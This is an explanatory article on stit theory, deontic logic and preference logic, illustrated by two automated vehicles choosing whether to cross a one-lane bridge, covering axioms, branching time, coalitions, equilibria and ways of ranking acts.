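# Stit theory, preference logics and game logics for modelling what agents bring about and what they value

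## The situation to be modelled

Stit theory, preference logics and game logics are three families of formal logic for describing agents that act among other agents. A formal logic is an artificial language with exact rules for when its sentences are true and which sentences follow from others. Stit theory (from "seeing to it that") describes what an agent's choice guarantees. Preference logics describe how an agent ranks possible outcomes. Game logics describe what an agent, or a group of agents choosing together, can force regardless of what the others do. Philosophers developed much of this work to analyse human action and obligation, and computer scientists now apply it to software agents, robots and vehicles.

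### Two vehicles at a bridge

Two automated vehicles, a and b, arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Each chooses whether to go or wait before learning the other's choice. The table gives the four outcomes, labelled h1 to h4, with a's payoff listed before b's.

| | b goes | b waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **a goes** | h1: 0, 0 (crash) | h2: 3, 2 |
| **a waits** | h3: 2, 3 | h4: 1, 1 |

*Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) retells an older, very similar case from the philosopher John Horty, in which two drivers head towards each other on a one-lane road and collide unless exactly one of them swerves. Horty gave each outcome a single value, 1 for a miss and 0 for a collision. The bridge case needs two values per outcome, because a and b disagree about who should cross first, and more than two levels, because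 a standstill is bad but less bad than a crash.

Suppose that a goes and b waits. Vehicle a crossed and there was no crash, but a did not ensure that there would be no crash, because the same act would have led to one if b had gone too. It could have ensured this by waiting, at the risk of a standstill. No action available to a would have ensured that exactly one vehicle crossed, since that also depends on b.

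Agent a prefers this outcome to the other three. Whether it prefers going to waiting is less clear, because going can lead to its best outcome or its worst. The table contains no rule of the road, so determining what a ought to do requires a further principle, either one that turns payoffs into obligations or a rule from elsewhere.

### Worlds, moments and histories

Logicians usually explain "necessarily" and "possibly" by means of possible worlds, complete ways that things might be. A model consists of a set of worlds, a relation that fixes which worlds are accessible from which (that is, which ones count as alternatives), and a valuation that fixes at which worlds each basic sentence is true. Truth is then always truth at a world:

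- □p, "necessarily p", is true at a world w if p is true at every world accessible from w.
- ◇p, "possibly p", is true at w if p is true at one or more worlds accessible from w.

Each operator can be defined in terms of the other, since ◇p is equivalent to ¬□¬p, "it is not necessary that not p". If the worlds are the four outcomes at the bridge, and each is accessible from all four, then "possibly there is a crash" is true at every world, including the three without a crash. "Necessarily there is a crash" is false at every world, including h1, where the crash happens.

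A formula is valid in a class of models if it is true at every world of every model in the class. Some formulas are valid for any accessibility relation, such as □(p → q) → (□p → □q), which means that if p necessarily implies q and p is necessary, then q is necessary. The validity of others depends on the relation. For example, □p → p, "what is necessary is true", is valid only where every world is accessible from itself. This dependence is useful because changing the relation turns the same two clauses into a logic of knowledge, preference or obligation.

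These simple worlds leave out time, which we need to make sense of "could have". Once both vehicles are on the bridge, a crash that was avoidable a moment earlier no longer is. Logicians capture this with a tree of possible futures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025), Saul Kripke sketched the idea in a letter to the logician Arthur Prior on 3 September 1958, and Prior developed it during the 1960s.

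The tree is a set of moments with a relation of earlier to later. No moment is earlier than itself. If one moment is earlier than a second and the second is earlier than a third, the first is earlier than the third. For any two different moments, either one is earlier than the other or some moment is earlier than both. If two different moments are both earlier than a third, one of those two is earlier than the other, so a moment can have many futures but only one past. A history is a maximal chain of moments, that is, one complete path through the tree.

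Because several histories can run through one moment, many logicians evaluate sentences at a pair m/h, where m is a moment and h is a history that runs through m. "It will be the case that p" is true at m/h if p is true at some later moment on h. "It is settled that p" is true at m/h if p is true at m/h′ for every history h′ through m.

Let m be the moment at which the two vehicles choose, so that h1 to h4 now stand for four histories that part at m. "There will be a crash" is true at m/h1 and false at m/h2, m/h3 and m/h4, so neither the crash nor its absence is settled at m. An instant later on h1, h1 is the only history left, and the crash is settled. Anyone who then says that a could have avoided it is talking about m. Prior thought that philosophers too seldom asked *when* a thing was possible, and here whether the crash can be avoided depends on the moment considered.

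Prior also considered a stricter reading of the future tense, named after the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, on which something "will" happen only if it happens on every history through the present moment. On this reading, it is false at m that the vehicles will crash and also false that a will get across. Some defend this reading, but it gives us no way to talk about the history that in fact comes about, which we need to do to describe what a did. Stit theory therefore works with pairs of a moment and a history, and represents a choice as the set of histories that an act leaves open.

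### The bridge as a game

Game theory can describe the same encounter without a tree, as a strategic game in which the players choose independently, so that no choice influences another, and concurrently, so that no player knows the others' choices when making its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) breaks a game down into a set of players, a set of outcomes, a preference relation for each player, and a relation specifying which outcomes each player or group can impose or rule out. Preference logics deal with the preference relations, and game logics deal with what players and groups can impose or rule out.

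A preference relation for a holds between outcomes w and w′ when w is at least as good for a as w′. Theorists usually require that each outcome be at least as good as itself, that the relation be transitive, and that any two outcomes be comparable. Numerical payoffs define such a relation, with w at least as good for a as w′ when a's payoff in w is at least as high as in w′. The order from best to worst is h2, h3, h4, h1 for a and h3, h2, h4, h1 for b.

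A Nash equilibrium is a combination of acts, one for each player, in which no player would do better by changing only its own act. The bridge example has four combinations to check.

- Both go: a gets 0 and would get 2 by waiting, so this is no equilibrium.
- Both wait: a gets 1 and would get 3 by going, so this is none either.
- Only a goes: a gets 3 and would fall to 1 by waiting; b gets 2 and would fall to 0 by going. This is an equilibrium.
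- Only b goes: the same reasoning with the vehicles exchanged makes this an equilibrium too.

So there are two equilibria, and in each exactly one vehicle goes. (If the vehicles may randomise there is a third, in which each goes with probability one half. It yields 1.5 to each on average and a crash one time in four, so both vehicles do worse in it than in either of the other two.)

Agents a and b can each work out both equilibria and still not know which act to choose. If each plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both go and they crash. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* discusses the philosophical question of whether it is rational to choose as game theory prescribes. An equilibrium is a fact about incentives, and nothing in its definition makes it obligatory to play one's part in it or wrong to depart from it.

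### What ought to be the case

Obligation cannot be modelled as necessity, because obligations can be broken. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, uses the example of the norm that a car should stop at a stop sign. If this norm meant that the car stops in every accessible world, the car could never break it, but a car whose brakes have failed does break it.

Deontic logic (from the Greek *déon*, that which is binding) is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established it as a field in 1951, and the system now known as standard deontic logic is a tidied version of his proposal. It keeps the possible worlds but swaps accessible worlds for ideal ones. "It is obligatory that p", written Op, is true at a world w if p is true at every world that is ideal by the standards in force at w. The other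 two notions follow by definition:

- Permission: Pp means ¬O¬p. It is not obligatory that p be false, so p is true in at least one ideal world.
- Prohibition: Fp means O¬p. It is obligatory that p be false, so p is true in no ideal world.

One could as well start from permission or prohibition and define the rest. Where neither p nor its negation is obligatory, p is optional.

The system adds two axioms to ordinary propositional logic. The first, K, is the formula about implication given earlier, with O in place of □. The second, D, is Op → ¬O¬p, which excludes conflicts of obligation. D holds because the semantics requires at least one ideal world for every world, and if p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would have to be true in that ideal world. The rules of inference are modus ponens (from p and p → q, infer q) and a rule that whatever is provable is obligatory. The second rule oddly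 makes every logical truth a duty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) treats it mainly as a technical convenience.

The formula Op → p is deliberately left out of standard deontic logic, because the actual world need not be among the ideal ones. Shea-Blymyer classes the logic as S5, a stronger system that contains this formula, so every obligation would be fulfilled. Pigozzi and van der Torre class it as KD, after its two axioms, which must be right if agents can violate norms.

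To apply the system to the bridge, we must specify which worlds are ideal. A natural choice is h2 and h3, since both vehicles rank them above the other two. Let "the road is clear" mean that the vehicles do not block each other on the bridge, which is true unless both go. The road is clear in both ideal worlds, so it ought to be that the road is clear. But a goes in one ideal world and waits in the other, so it is neither obligatory that a goes nor obligatory that a waits, and the same holds for b. Each vehicle is permitted to go, but it is forbidden that both go.

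All of this is consistent, but it does not help a vehicle at the bridge decide whether to wait. The obligation that the road be clear amounts to "it ought to be that a waits or b waits", which does not assign the waiting to either vehicle. Naming one vehicle does not fully solve the problem. "It ought to be that a waits" is true when a waits in every ideal world, whether a stops of its own accord or the road authority lowers a barrier in front of it. The operator O applies to states of affairs, and a state of affairs can be good without any agent being responsible for bringing it about. Expressing a duty that falls on a requires a way to write that a *sees to* something, which standard deontic logic lacks. There is a long-running dispute over whether adding one is enough, so that what a ought to do is simply what it ought to be that a does.

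Another problem is that if p is obligatory and p implies q, then q is obligatory, so "you ought to mail the letter" entails "you ought to mail the letter or burn it". This is Ross's paradox, which many logicians attribute to the ordinary use of "or". A more serious problem for the bridge example is that worlds are either ideal or not, so a crash counts as no worse than a standstill. Expressing obligations for when the ideal is out of reach, such as "if neither will give way to the other, at least both should wait", requires ranking worlds instead of just dividing them into two groups.

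These gaps partly explain why Pigozzi and van der Torre take preference, agency and norms as the central concepts of deontic logic for many agents. Preference supplies the ranking among imperfect worlds, and agency ties an obligation to whoever must meet it. Norms are the rules, such as a right of way at bridges, from which obligations arise in a given situation. Standard deontic logic represents the obligations but not these rules. Of the fifteen open challenges they list, eleven involve norms, four involve agency and four involve preference, with some counted twice. This emphasis reflects their view that norms, rather than ideal worlds or preferences, belong at the centre of the subject. The last challenge is to join an explicit account of norms with decision and game theory, which they thought nobody had yet done.

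### Proof and computation

A logical system is *sound* for a class of models if everything it proves is valid in that class, and *complete* if everything valid in the class has a proof. Standard deontic logic is both sound and complete for the class of models in which every world has at least one ideal world. If a system is sound but incomplete, we may fail to find a proof only because an axiom is missing.

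A logic is *decidable* if some algorithm can determine in finite time whether any given formula is valid. Even then, the algorithm may take too long to be useful in practice. Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed grows with the size of the input. For example, in the truth-table test for ordinary propositional logic, each additional basic sentence doubles the number of rows, so a formula with twenty basic sentences needs 1,048,576 rows.

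*Model checking* is a more modest task, in which the model is given and the algorithm only decides whether a formula is true in it. To check "it ought to be that the road is clear" in the four worlds of the bridge, the algorithm looks up the ideal worlds, h2 and h3, finds the road clear in both, and returns "true". For standard deontic logic on a finite model, the amount of computation grows roughly with the size of the model times the length of the formula. It can rise steeply once the language also covers choices, strategies or what each vehicle knows.

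## Stit theory and what a choice guarantees

Stit theory adds an operator for what an agent *sees to*, which standard deontic logic lacks. It starts from the idea that to act is to rule out futures. An agent can seldom select a single future. For example, no act of a's leads to h2 whatever b does. But a can rule out some histories, as it does with h1 and h2 by waiting. On this view, a brings about whatever is true on every history that its choice leaves open. Rong and Ding (2025) express the same idea in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, where to see to it that p is to rule out every world in which p is false.

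This standard is demanding, but under it a does the same thing on h1 and h2, and the difference between them is due to b. If a's doings instead included everything that came about once it had acted, going would count as causing a crash on h1 and as avoiding one on h2, although a acts the same way on both. The standard also applies equally to a person, a program or a vehicle, and it requires no prior theory of what an action is.

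The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) lists Stig Kanger among the founders of the modern subject and his student Ingmar Pörn among those who developed it. Brian Chellas gave the first clearly semantic account in 1969. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced the sentence form "i sees to it that p" in 1988. Perloff defended this form in *Stit and the language of agency* (1991), after Donald Davidson had rejected modal treatments of agency. Belnap, Perloff and Ming Xu set out the mature theory in *Facing the Future* (2001).

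### Choices as sets of histories

The model starts from the tree of moments and histories described earlier. Write H_m for the set of histories that run through moment m. To the tree we add a set of agents and a function, Choice, which gives each agent at each moment a partition of H_m. This means that it divides H_m into non-empty sets so that every history through m belongs to exactly one of them. Each set is one choice open to the agent, and the choice it makes at m/h is the set that contains h. At the bridge:

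- a's choices are to go, {h1, h2}, and to wait, {h3, h4}.
- b's choices are to go, {h1, h3}, and to wait, {h2, h4}.

An agent with nothing to decide at m has a single choice, the whole of H_m. In *Logics of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) adds that a choice in this sense need not be conscious, since a person can raise an arm without deciding to.

The partitions must meet two conditions. One is *no choice between undivided histories*: if two histories run together until some moment later than m, every choice at m contains both or neither. Suppose the road forks beyond the bridge, so that h2 is really two histories, one where a later turns left and one where it turns right. Vehicle a cannot choose between them at m and has to wait until it reaches the fork.

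The other condition is *independence of agents*. However we pick one choice for each agent, at least one history must belong to all of them. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) explains this as meaning that no agent can deprive another of a choice open to it at that moment. The bridge example meets this condition because each of the four combinations contains a history. Each contains exactly one, as in most of game theory, but Bentzen (2009), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, points out that stit theory does not require this. If the road is icy, "a goes, b waits" may contain one history in which a crosses and another in which it slides off.

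All this assumes that more than one future is open. Bentzen thinks free action requires this, but considers it irrelevant that the same models could equally represent artificial agents whose behaviour is determined. For a vehicle whose software fixes its response to every sensor reading, we can read the tree as the options the software has to select from.

### Two operators

Three clauses give the truth conditions.

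- □p now stands for "it is settled that p": p is true on every history in H_m.
- [a]p, "a sees to it that p", is true at m/h if p is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the choice that a makes at m/h. This is the Chellas operator, or cstit.
- [a dstit]p is true at m/h if [a]p is true there and, in addition, p is false at m/h″ for at least one history h″ in H_m. This is the deliberative operator, or dstit.

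Let p be "there will be no crash". If a waits, only histories h3 and h4 remain open, and p is true on both, so a sees to it that there is no crash. Since p is false on h1, a also sees to this in the deliberative sense. If a goes, h1 and h2 remain open, and p is false on h1 but true on h2. So a sees to neither a crash nor its absence, even on h2, where a gets across safely.

Cstit and dstit differ on facts that nobody could have changed. "There will be a crash or there will not" is true on all four histories, and hence on every history in any choice. Under cstit, every agent therefore sees to it that this is true, whatever the agent does. The same holds for facts that are already settled, such as that the bridge has one lane. Dstit rules out both cases because its extra clause requires the statement to be false on some history. Ramírez Abarca traces the name "deliberative" to Aristotle's remark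 that we deliberate only about what could be otherwise. The name does not mean that the agent acted deliberately.

Dstit has an awkward logic in return. By waiting, a deliberatively sees to it that there is no crash, and "no crash" implies "crash or no crash", but a does not deliberatively see to the latter. So an agent need not see to everything that follows from what it sees to. Most of the technical work uses cstit, and little is lost by this, since each operator is definable from the other with the help of □:

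- [a dstit]p is equivalent to [a]p ∧ ¬□p.
- [a]p is equivalent to [a dstit]p ∨ □p.

### The axioms

Both □ and the Chellas operator look at all the histories in one block of a partition. For □ the block is the whole of H_m, and for [a] it is a's choice. Any operator of this kind obeys the four axioms of the system S5. For an agent i they are:

- K: [i](p → q) → ([i]p → [i]q). An agent sees to whatever follows from what it sees to. By waiting, a also sees to it that a waits or it rains.
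- T: [i]p → p. What an agent sees to is true, unlike what it is obliged to do.
- 4: [i]p → [i][i]p. If an agent sees to p, it sees to it that it does.
- 5: ¬[i]p → [i]¬[i]p. If an agent does not see to p, it sees to it that it does not.

When □ replaces [i], the axioms describe what is settled. For example, T becomes "what is settled is true", and 5 becomes "if p is not settled, it is settled that p is not settled".

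Two more axioms connect the operators. The formula □p → [i]p, "whatever is settled, every agent sees to", is the feature of cstit that dstit removes. The *independence axiom* for two agents is

◇[a]p ∧ ◇[b]q → ◇([a]p ∧ [b]q).

If a can see to p and b can see to q, then both can do so at once, and the same holds for more than two agents. The rules are modus ponens and the rule that whatever is provable is settled. Xu proved in the 1990s that this system is sound and complete for the models just described.

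Each vehicle can see to its own going, so by the independence axiom there is a history on which both a and b go, which on a one-lane bridge means a crash. The axiom also implies that if one agent can guarantee something, no other agent can guarantee the opposite. If a could see to p and b could see to ¬p, some history would make both true, which is impossible. Since a can ensure that there is no crash, b cannot ensure that there is one.

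Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) found in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* that, with two or more agents, □p is equivalent to [a][b]p. We can therefore define "settled" from the agents' operators and drop it from the basic vocabulary. In the payoff table, [a]p is true when p holds in every cell of the row a has chosen, and [b]p is true when p holds in every cell of the column b has chosen. So [a][b]p requires p to hold in every column that crosses a's row, and those columns cover the whole table.

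As a claim about agency, the equivalence means that a can see to it that b sees to p only if p was settled anyway, so vehicle a has no action that makes b wait.

### Ability and refraining

The formula ◇[a]p means that a is *able* to see to it that p. It is true at m when some history through m lies in a choice by a that guarantees p. Vehicle a is able to see to it that there is no crash, but not that there is a crash or that exactly one vehicle crosses. By axiom 5 for □, an agent's abilities are the same on every history through a moment. So on h1, where a goes and crashes, it is still true at m that a could have ensured that there was no crash, as the tree was meant to show. Ramírez Abarca calls this *causal* ability because it requires only that a suitable choice exist, whether or not the agent knows which one it is.

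An agent can fail to do something without refraining from it, as when a person is not flying to the moon. Following von Wright, many stit theorists therefore say that agent a refrains from seeing to p when it does not see to p but could have: ¬[a]p ∧ ◇[a]p. On h2, a refrains from ensuring that there is no crash, even though no crash occurs.

What about refraining from refraining? Take the simple sense first, in which refraining is just not doing, ¬[a]p. By axiom 5, ¬[a]p implies [a]¬[a]p, and by axiom T, [a]¬[a]p implies ¬[a]p. The two are equivalent, so an omission is as much a product of the agent's choice as an act is. Negating both sides gives

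¬[a]¬[a]p ↔ [a]p,

and refraining from refraining is simply doing.

Von Wright's sense gives a slightly different result. To refrain from refraining from p, a must be able to refrain from p but not do so. If a is not refraining from p, either it sees to p or it is unable to. But a can refrain from p only at a moment when it is able to see to p, so it must see to p. Being able to refrain also requires a choice that does not guarantee p, so p is not settled. Together these give [a]p ∧ ¬□p, which is exactly [a dstit]p. Applying the ordinary notion of refraining twice therefore yields dstit, which gives a reason for using the operator besides excluding tautologies.

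### What the pair does

When both vehicles go, neither alone sees to the crash, so we need an operator for coalitions to say who does. In the usual version, a coalition's choice at m/h is the intersection of its members' choices, and [C]p is true if p is true on every history in that intersection. At h1, a's choice is {h1, h2} and b's is {h1, h3}. They share only h1, so the pair sees to the crash. The table gives the deliberative reading for all four histories.

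| | a alone | b alone | a and b together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **h1: both go** | neither a crash nor its absence | neither a crash nor its absence | a crash |
| **h2: only a goes** | neither a crash nor its absence | no crash | only a crosses |
| **h3: only b goes** | no crash | neither a crash nor its absence | only b crosses |
| **h4: both wait** | no crash | no crash | a standstill |

On h2, the vehicle that stays put, b, makes the bridge safe. On h4, each vehicle makes it safe independently of the other.

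Ramírez Abarca finds the same structure in a scene adapted from *The Brothers Karamazov*. Mitya and Smerdyakov can each fight Fyodor or leave, and Fyodor gets badly hurt only if both fight. If they do, they have seen to the injury together, but neither has seen to it alone or could have. In another scene, either man can ensure by himself that Fyodor gets hurt, and neither can prevent it alone. Smerdyakov attacks and Mitya leaves, so Smerdyakov has seen to the injury, and Mitya has refrained from seeing to it although he could have.

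Under the group operator, a and b together see to the crash even though they had no common plan and neither wanted it. Determining whether either deserves blame requires more than stit. Adding members to a coalition never leaves more histories open, so a, b and a passing cyclist also see to the crash. To find the contributors, we have to look for the smallest coalition that sees to it.

Some logicians, including Jan Broersen, use a weaker definition, under which a coalition's choice must lie within the overlap of its members' choices but may be smaller. The coalition could then guarantee something that its members' separate choices, even combined, leave open. Rong and Ding show that, with two or more agents, both definitions make the same formulas valid if the language mentions only individuals and the group of all agents. The choice of definition matters if the language also mentions coalitions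 of intermediate size, and the stricter definition then makes the logic undecidable for three or more agents.

### Adding time

In the basic theory, an act has its effect at the moment of choice, and "there will be no crash" counts as such an effect because it is already true or false of each history. *Temporal* stit adds operators for later and earlier times. If time is discrete, Xp means that p is true at the next moment on the same history, and [a]Xp means that a sees to it that p will be true then. This fits machines well, since the result of a system's action usually appears in the next state. Temporal operators can also express the condition about undivided histories, which no formula without them can express, according to *Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics* (2019).

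Rong and Ding interpret such a language in *interpreted systems*, a kind of model from computer science. Each history is an endless sequence of stages numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the world is in some state at each stage. Two histories are identical at stage t if their states agree at every stage before t, and a set of histories identical at t serves as a moment. Within it, a relation for each agent links the histories on which that agent performs the same act at t. Suppose the vehicles meet at stage 5. Then h1 to h4 have the same states from stage 0 to stage 4, so they are all identical at stage 5, but no two of them are identical at stage 6. The axiom behind this is [Agt]Xp → X□p, where Agt is the group of all agents. This means that whatever all agents together see to for the next stage is settled once that stage arrives.

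These models also contain obligations, which they lay down directly. At every stage, at least one of the acts open to each agent counts as allowed, and O_a p is true if p is true on every history on which a performs an allowed act. Suppose that the rule at the bridge gives b priority, so that a may only wait. Then a ought to see to it that there is no crash. Each agent's obligations concern only its own acts, so the logic has no way to require the two vehicles jointly to play one of their equilibria. Rong and Ding accept this, because they think that the law should not make such demands. (Horty's dominance ought, by contrast, computes what an agent ought to do from the values of histories.)

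Combining time with obligation lets them describe legal powers. If b offers to sell a phone, a has the power to create two obligations at the next stage, its own to pay and b's to hand over the phone. They write this as

◇[a]X(O_a[a]p ∧ O_b[b]q),

with p for the payment and q for the transfer. No such change can take effect within a single stage, because which acts are allowed at a stage does not depend on what anyone does at it. They admit that the formula is only an approximation. The effect may come later than the next stage, and ◇ expresses what a is physically able to do, whereas a legal power is something else.

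Rong and Ding prove that their axioms are sound and complete for these models and that the logic is decidable. *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (van Berkel 2023) credits Emiliano Lorini with the first complete axioms for time without discrete steps, published in 2013. Ramírez Abarca explains that Lorini's axioms are complete for models that may select some of the paths through a tree as histories, provided that every moment lies on at least one of them. If every path must count as a history, more formulas become valid. For example, suppose that, whatever happens, it always remains possible that p will later be settled. In a full tree, we can then follow one such possibility after another to trace a history on which p is settled again and again, but a model with selected histories may leave that path out.

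### Strategies

A single choice may guarantee less than a plan. Suppose that whenever both vehicles wait, they face the same choice again, so that h4 stands for many histories. Vehicle a does not guarantee that there will never be a crash by waiting now, because both may go in the next round. It can guarantee this by waiting in every round, but it may then never get across.

*Strategic* stit deals with such cases. A strategy for vehicle a picks one of its choices at every moment it may reach, and admits the histories that always stay within the choices picked. Vehicle a can strategically guarantee p if it has a strategy that admits only histories on which p is true.

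It is harder to say what vehicle a strategically *sees to* at a given m/h. On h2, vehicle a crosses in the first round, and the history does not determine what it would have done in a second. Many strategies fit the same history, so a moment and a history do not determine which one the vehicle is following. Strategic stit has therefore mostly been a theory of what agents can guarantee, which brings it close to game logic.

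### Is independence too strong?

Bentzen calls independence of agents "rather strong" and also central to the whole account of agency. Cases that seem to violate it are easy to find. Suppose a fleet operator can stop b remotely at the moment b sets off. If "stop b" and "go" are choices that the operator and b have at the same moment, independence requires a history that belongs to both, but there is none.

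The usual answer is that we have described the choices wrongly. b controls whether it starts its motor, but whether it then moves also depends on the operator. Independence also restricts only simultaneous choices, so the theory allows a to drive onto the bridge and take away b's chance of a clear crossing a moment later. Bentzen adds that strategic games rest on the same assumption, so anyone who rejects it for stit would also have to give up the payoff table. These replies seem right to me, but they leave the modeller with work to do.

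Independence fails if a designer lists an act that two agents cannot both do, such as "cross the bridge" or "take the last parking space". A logic can also omit the independence condition. Balbiani and colleagues note that Chellas's original operator did not have it.

Influence is harder to model. We saw that a cannot see to it that b sees to p unless p is settled, and this remains true if b acts later. Suppose that a now sees to it that b will see to p at the next moment. The histories through that next moment are undivided now, so a's choice contains either all of them or none. Hence b sees to p on every one of them, and p is settled when b comes to act. In the deliberative sense, then, no agent can see to it that another agent sees to something. If a flashes its lights and b waits in response but could still have gone, a has not seen to b's waiting.

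A defender can accept this, since agent a did not guarantee what agent b was free not to do. But agents often act on one another through requests, threats and signals, which stit theory has to describe indirectly, for instance as changes in what the other agent knows or is obliged to do.

### Effort, intention and means

Guarantees do not come in degrees. Suppose a's brakes fail once in a million stops, and the model includes a history on which they fail and a slides into b. Then a cannot see to it that there is no crash, however carefully it drives, and a careful attempt counts for no more than a careless one. The modeller can leave such histories out, but then every guarantee is relative to what they chose to ignore. The alternative is to add probabilities and use them to define a weaker notion than seeing to it.

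Intention is missing too. Ramírez Abarca recalls Davidson's example of someone who turns on a light at night and unknowingly alerts a burglar. If the burglar is sure to notice, the person sees to it that the burglar is alerted in the same sense that they see to it that the light is on.

Stit theorists reply that what an agent brought about and what it intended are separate questions, and that the theory can answer the first without ruling out an account of the second. Bentzen marks some of the outcomes of each action as intended. Ramírez Abarca adds an operator I_a for a's present intentions and defines intentional action as [a]p ∧ I_a[a]p, which holds for the light but not for the burglar. Some philosophers of action would object that this starts in the wrong place. We do things unintentionally only by doing other things intentionally, they would say, so a logic of action should begin with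 attempts. The objection is stronger for people than for a vehicle, because we can list a vehicle's choices without first deciding whether it has intentions.

*Action Theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard 2018) classes stit with the theories that identify an action with its result. If agent a can wait either by braking or by stalling its engine, and both leave the same histories open, the model treats them as one choice. This doesn't matter if we only want to know what a guaranteed. When the manner of acting matters, for example because the law forbids stalling on the approach to a bridge, we can include the stalled engine among the facts that distinguish histories, or label choices with action types such as "brake" and "stall".

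## Preference logics and the ordering of outcomes

Stit theory describes what agent a guarantees by going or waiting, but not whether a would want the result. In a preference logic, we start from a ranking of outcomes and work out what follows from it. Preference logics rest on the view that to value something is to rank it against something else. We can know that a prefers crossing second to a standstill without knowing how strong that preference is, and much practical reasoning needs only the ranking. For example, we found the two equilibria at the bridge just by checking which of two payoffs was higher, so any other numbers in the same order would have given the same equilibria.

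Economists reached a similar view before logicians did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could accurately measure quantities of pleasure, so social scientists should make only *ordinal* comparisons of what ranks above what. Economists then treated preference as the basic notion instead of deriving it from amounts of pleasure.

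### The first laws of "better"

The usual starting point for the logic of preference is Sören Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957). Von Wright followed with *The Logic of Preference* (1963). Both added a connective for "better" to propositional logic, so that p > q means that the state of affairs p is better than the state of affairs q. According to van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2008), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, von Wright's logic comes down to five principles:

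- Asymmetry: if p > q, then not q > p.
- Transitivity: if p > q and q > r, then p > r.
- Expansion: p > q is equivalent to (p ∧ ¬q) > (¬p ∧ q).
- Distribution: p is better than "q or r" exactly if p is better than q and p is better than r. The same holds with the disjunction on the other side.
- Amplification: p > q is equivalent to (p ∧ r) > (q ∧ r) together with (p ∧ ¬r) > (q ∧ ¬r), where r is any basic sentence that occurs in neither p nor q.

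Von Wright arrived at expansion by thinking of preferences as attitudes to change. Someone who prefers p to q would rather lose q than p if they have both, and would rather gain p alone than q alone if they have neither. In both cases, they are comparing p without q to q without p.

These principles let us prove, without using numbers, that a good thing is better than a bad thing. Suppose that p is better than its absence (p > ¬p) and that q is worse than its absence (¬q > q). By amplification, the first assumption gives (p ∧ q) > (¬p ∧ q), and the second gives (p ∧ ¬q) > (p ∧ q). By transitivity, (p ∧ ¬q) > (¬p ∧ q), which by expansion is p > q.

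Not all the principles have lasted. Van Benthem and colleagues tested them against a semantics in which p > q means that every p-world is better than every q-world that agrees with it on everything else. Distribution and amplification hold in this semantics. Asymmetry holds if p and q are each true in some world. Transitivity holds if the middle term is true in some world and "everything else" means the same thing throughout. If "everything else" means whatever the two sentences do not mention, its meaning changes from one comparison to the next, and transitivity can fail.

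Expansion is valid in only one direction, as the bridge example shows. Let p be "a goes" and q be "b goes". The only outcome with p but not q is h2, and the only one with q but not p is h3. Vehicle a prefers h2 to h3, so by expansion it prefers "a goes" to "b goes". But a also goes in h1, the crash, which is worse for a than h3. Expansion ignores h1 because both sentences are true there. The logician R. E. Jennings concluded that expansion is a principle of choice, not of preference. That fits the bridge example, since someone who must pick either h2 or h3 can ignore the crash.

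Amplification conflicts with the rule of substitution. Logicians normally expect a law to remain valid when they replace a basic sentence in it with any other sentence. But if we replace r with p in amplification, we have to compare the contradiction p ∧ ¬p with q ∧ ¬p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives this conflict as the reason the principle, unlike the other four, is rare in later systems.

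### A betterness order over worlds

Halldén and von Wright worked with sentences. Most later logicians start with a *betterness order*, a relation ≥ between worlds, where w ≥ v means that w is at least as good as v. They usually require that every world be at least as good as itself and that the relation be transitive, but not that any two worlds be comparable. If w ≥ v but not v ≥ w, then w is strictly better. Two operators describe the order from the standpoint of a given world:

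- ⟨≥⟩p is true at w if p is true in some world at least as good as w.
- ⟨>⟩p is true at w if p is true in some world strictly better than w.

At the bridge, a ranks the outcomes h2, h3, h4, h1, from best to worst. At h3, ⟨>⟩"a goes" is true because a goes in h2, which a prefers to h3. At h2, ⟨>⟩p is false for every p because a has no better outcome. The formula ¬⟨>⟩⊤, where ⊤ is any tautology, is therefore true only at outcomes to which a prefers no other.

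The axioms for ⟨≥⟩ correspond to the two requirements on the order. The formula p → ⟨≥⟩p holds because each world is at least as good as itself, and ⟨≥⟩⟨≥⟩p → ⟨≥⟩p holds because the order is transitive. We cannot define ⟨>⟩ from ⟨≥⟩, so it needs axioms of its own. One of them, ⟨>⟩⟨≥⟩p → ⟨>⟩p, means that a strict improvement followed by a move to a world at least as good is still a strict improvement. Van Benthem and colleagues give a complete set of axioms.

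### From outcomes to acts

Vehicle a can go or wait. Going allows outcomes h1 (worth 0 to a) and h2 (worth 3), and waiting allows h3 (worth 2) and h4 (worth 1). To compare the two choices, we need a *lift*, a rule that turns a ranking of single outcomes into a ranking of sets of outcomes. The table applies five lifts to a's payoffs.

| X is better than Y if | Is going better than waiting? | Is waiting better than going? |
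| --- | --- | --- |
| every X-outcome beats every Y-outcome | no, h3 beats h1 | no, h2 beats h3 |
| for every Y-outcome, some X-outcome beats it | yes, h2 beats both h3 and h4 | no, nothing beats h2 |
| every X-outcome beats some Y-outcome | no, h1 beats nothing | yes, h3 and h4 both beat h1 |
| some X-outcome beats some Y-outcome | yes, h2 beats h3 | yes, h3 beats h1 |
| X beats Y whichever act b performs | no, h3 beats h1 if b goes | no, h2 beats h4 if b waits |

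Only two of the rules favour one act over the other, and they disagree. The rule that favours going compares the best outcome of each act, 3 against 2. The rule that favours waiting compares the worst, 0 against 1. In its weak form, with "matches or beats" for "beats", the best-case rule has the formula

□(a waits → ⟨≥⟩ a goes),

where □ means "in every world of the model". It is true for a, whereas □(a goes → ⟨≥⟩ a waits) is false at h2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a lift, which Shi and Sun studied in 2021, that requires the best-case and worst-case comparisons to agree. On that lift, neither act is better.

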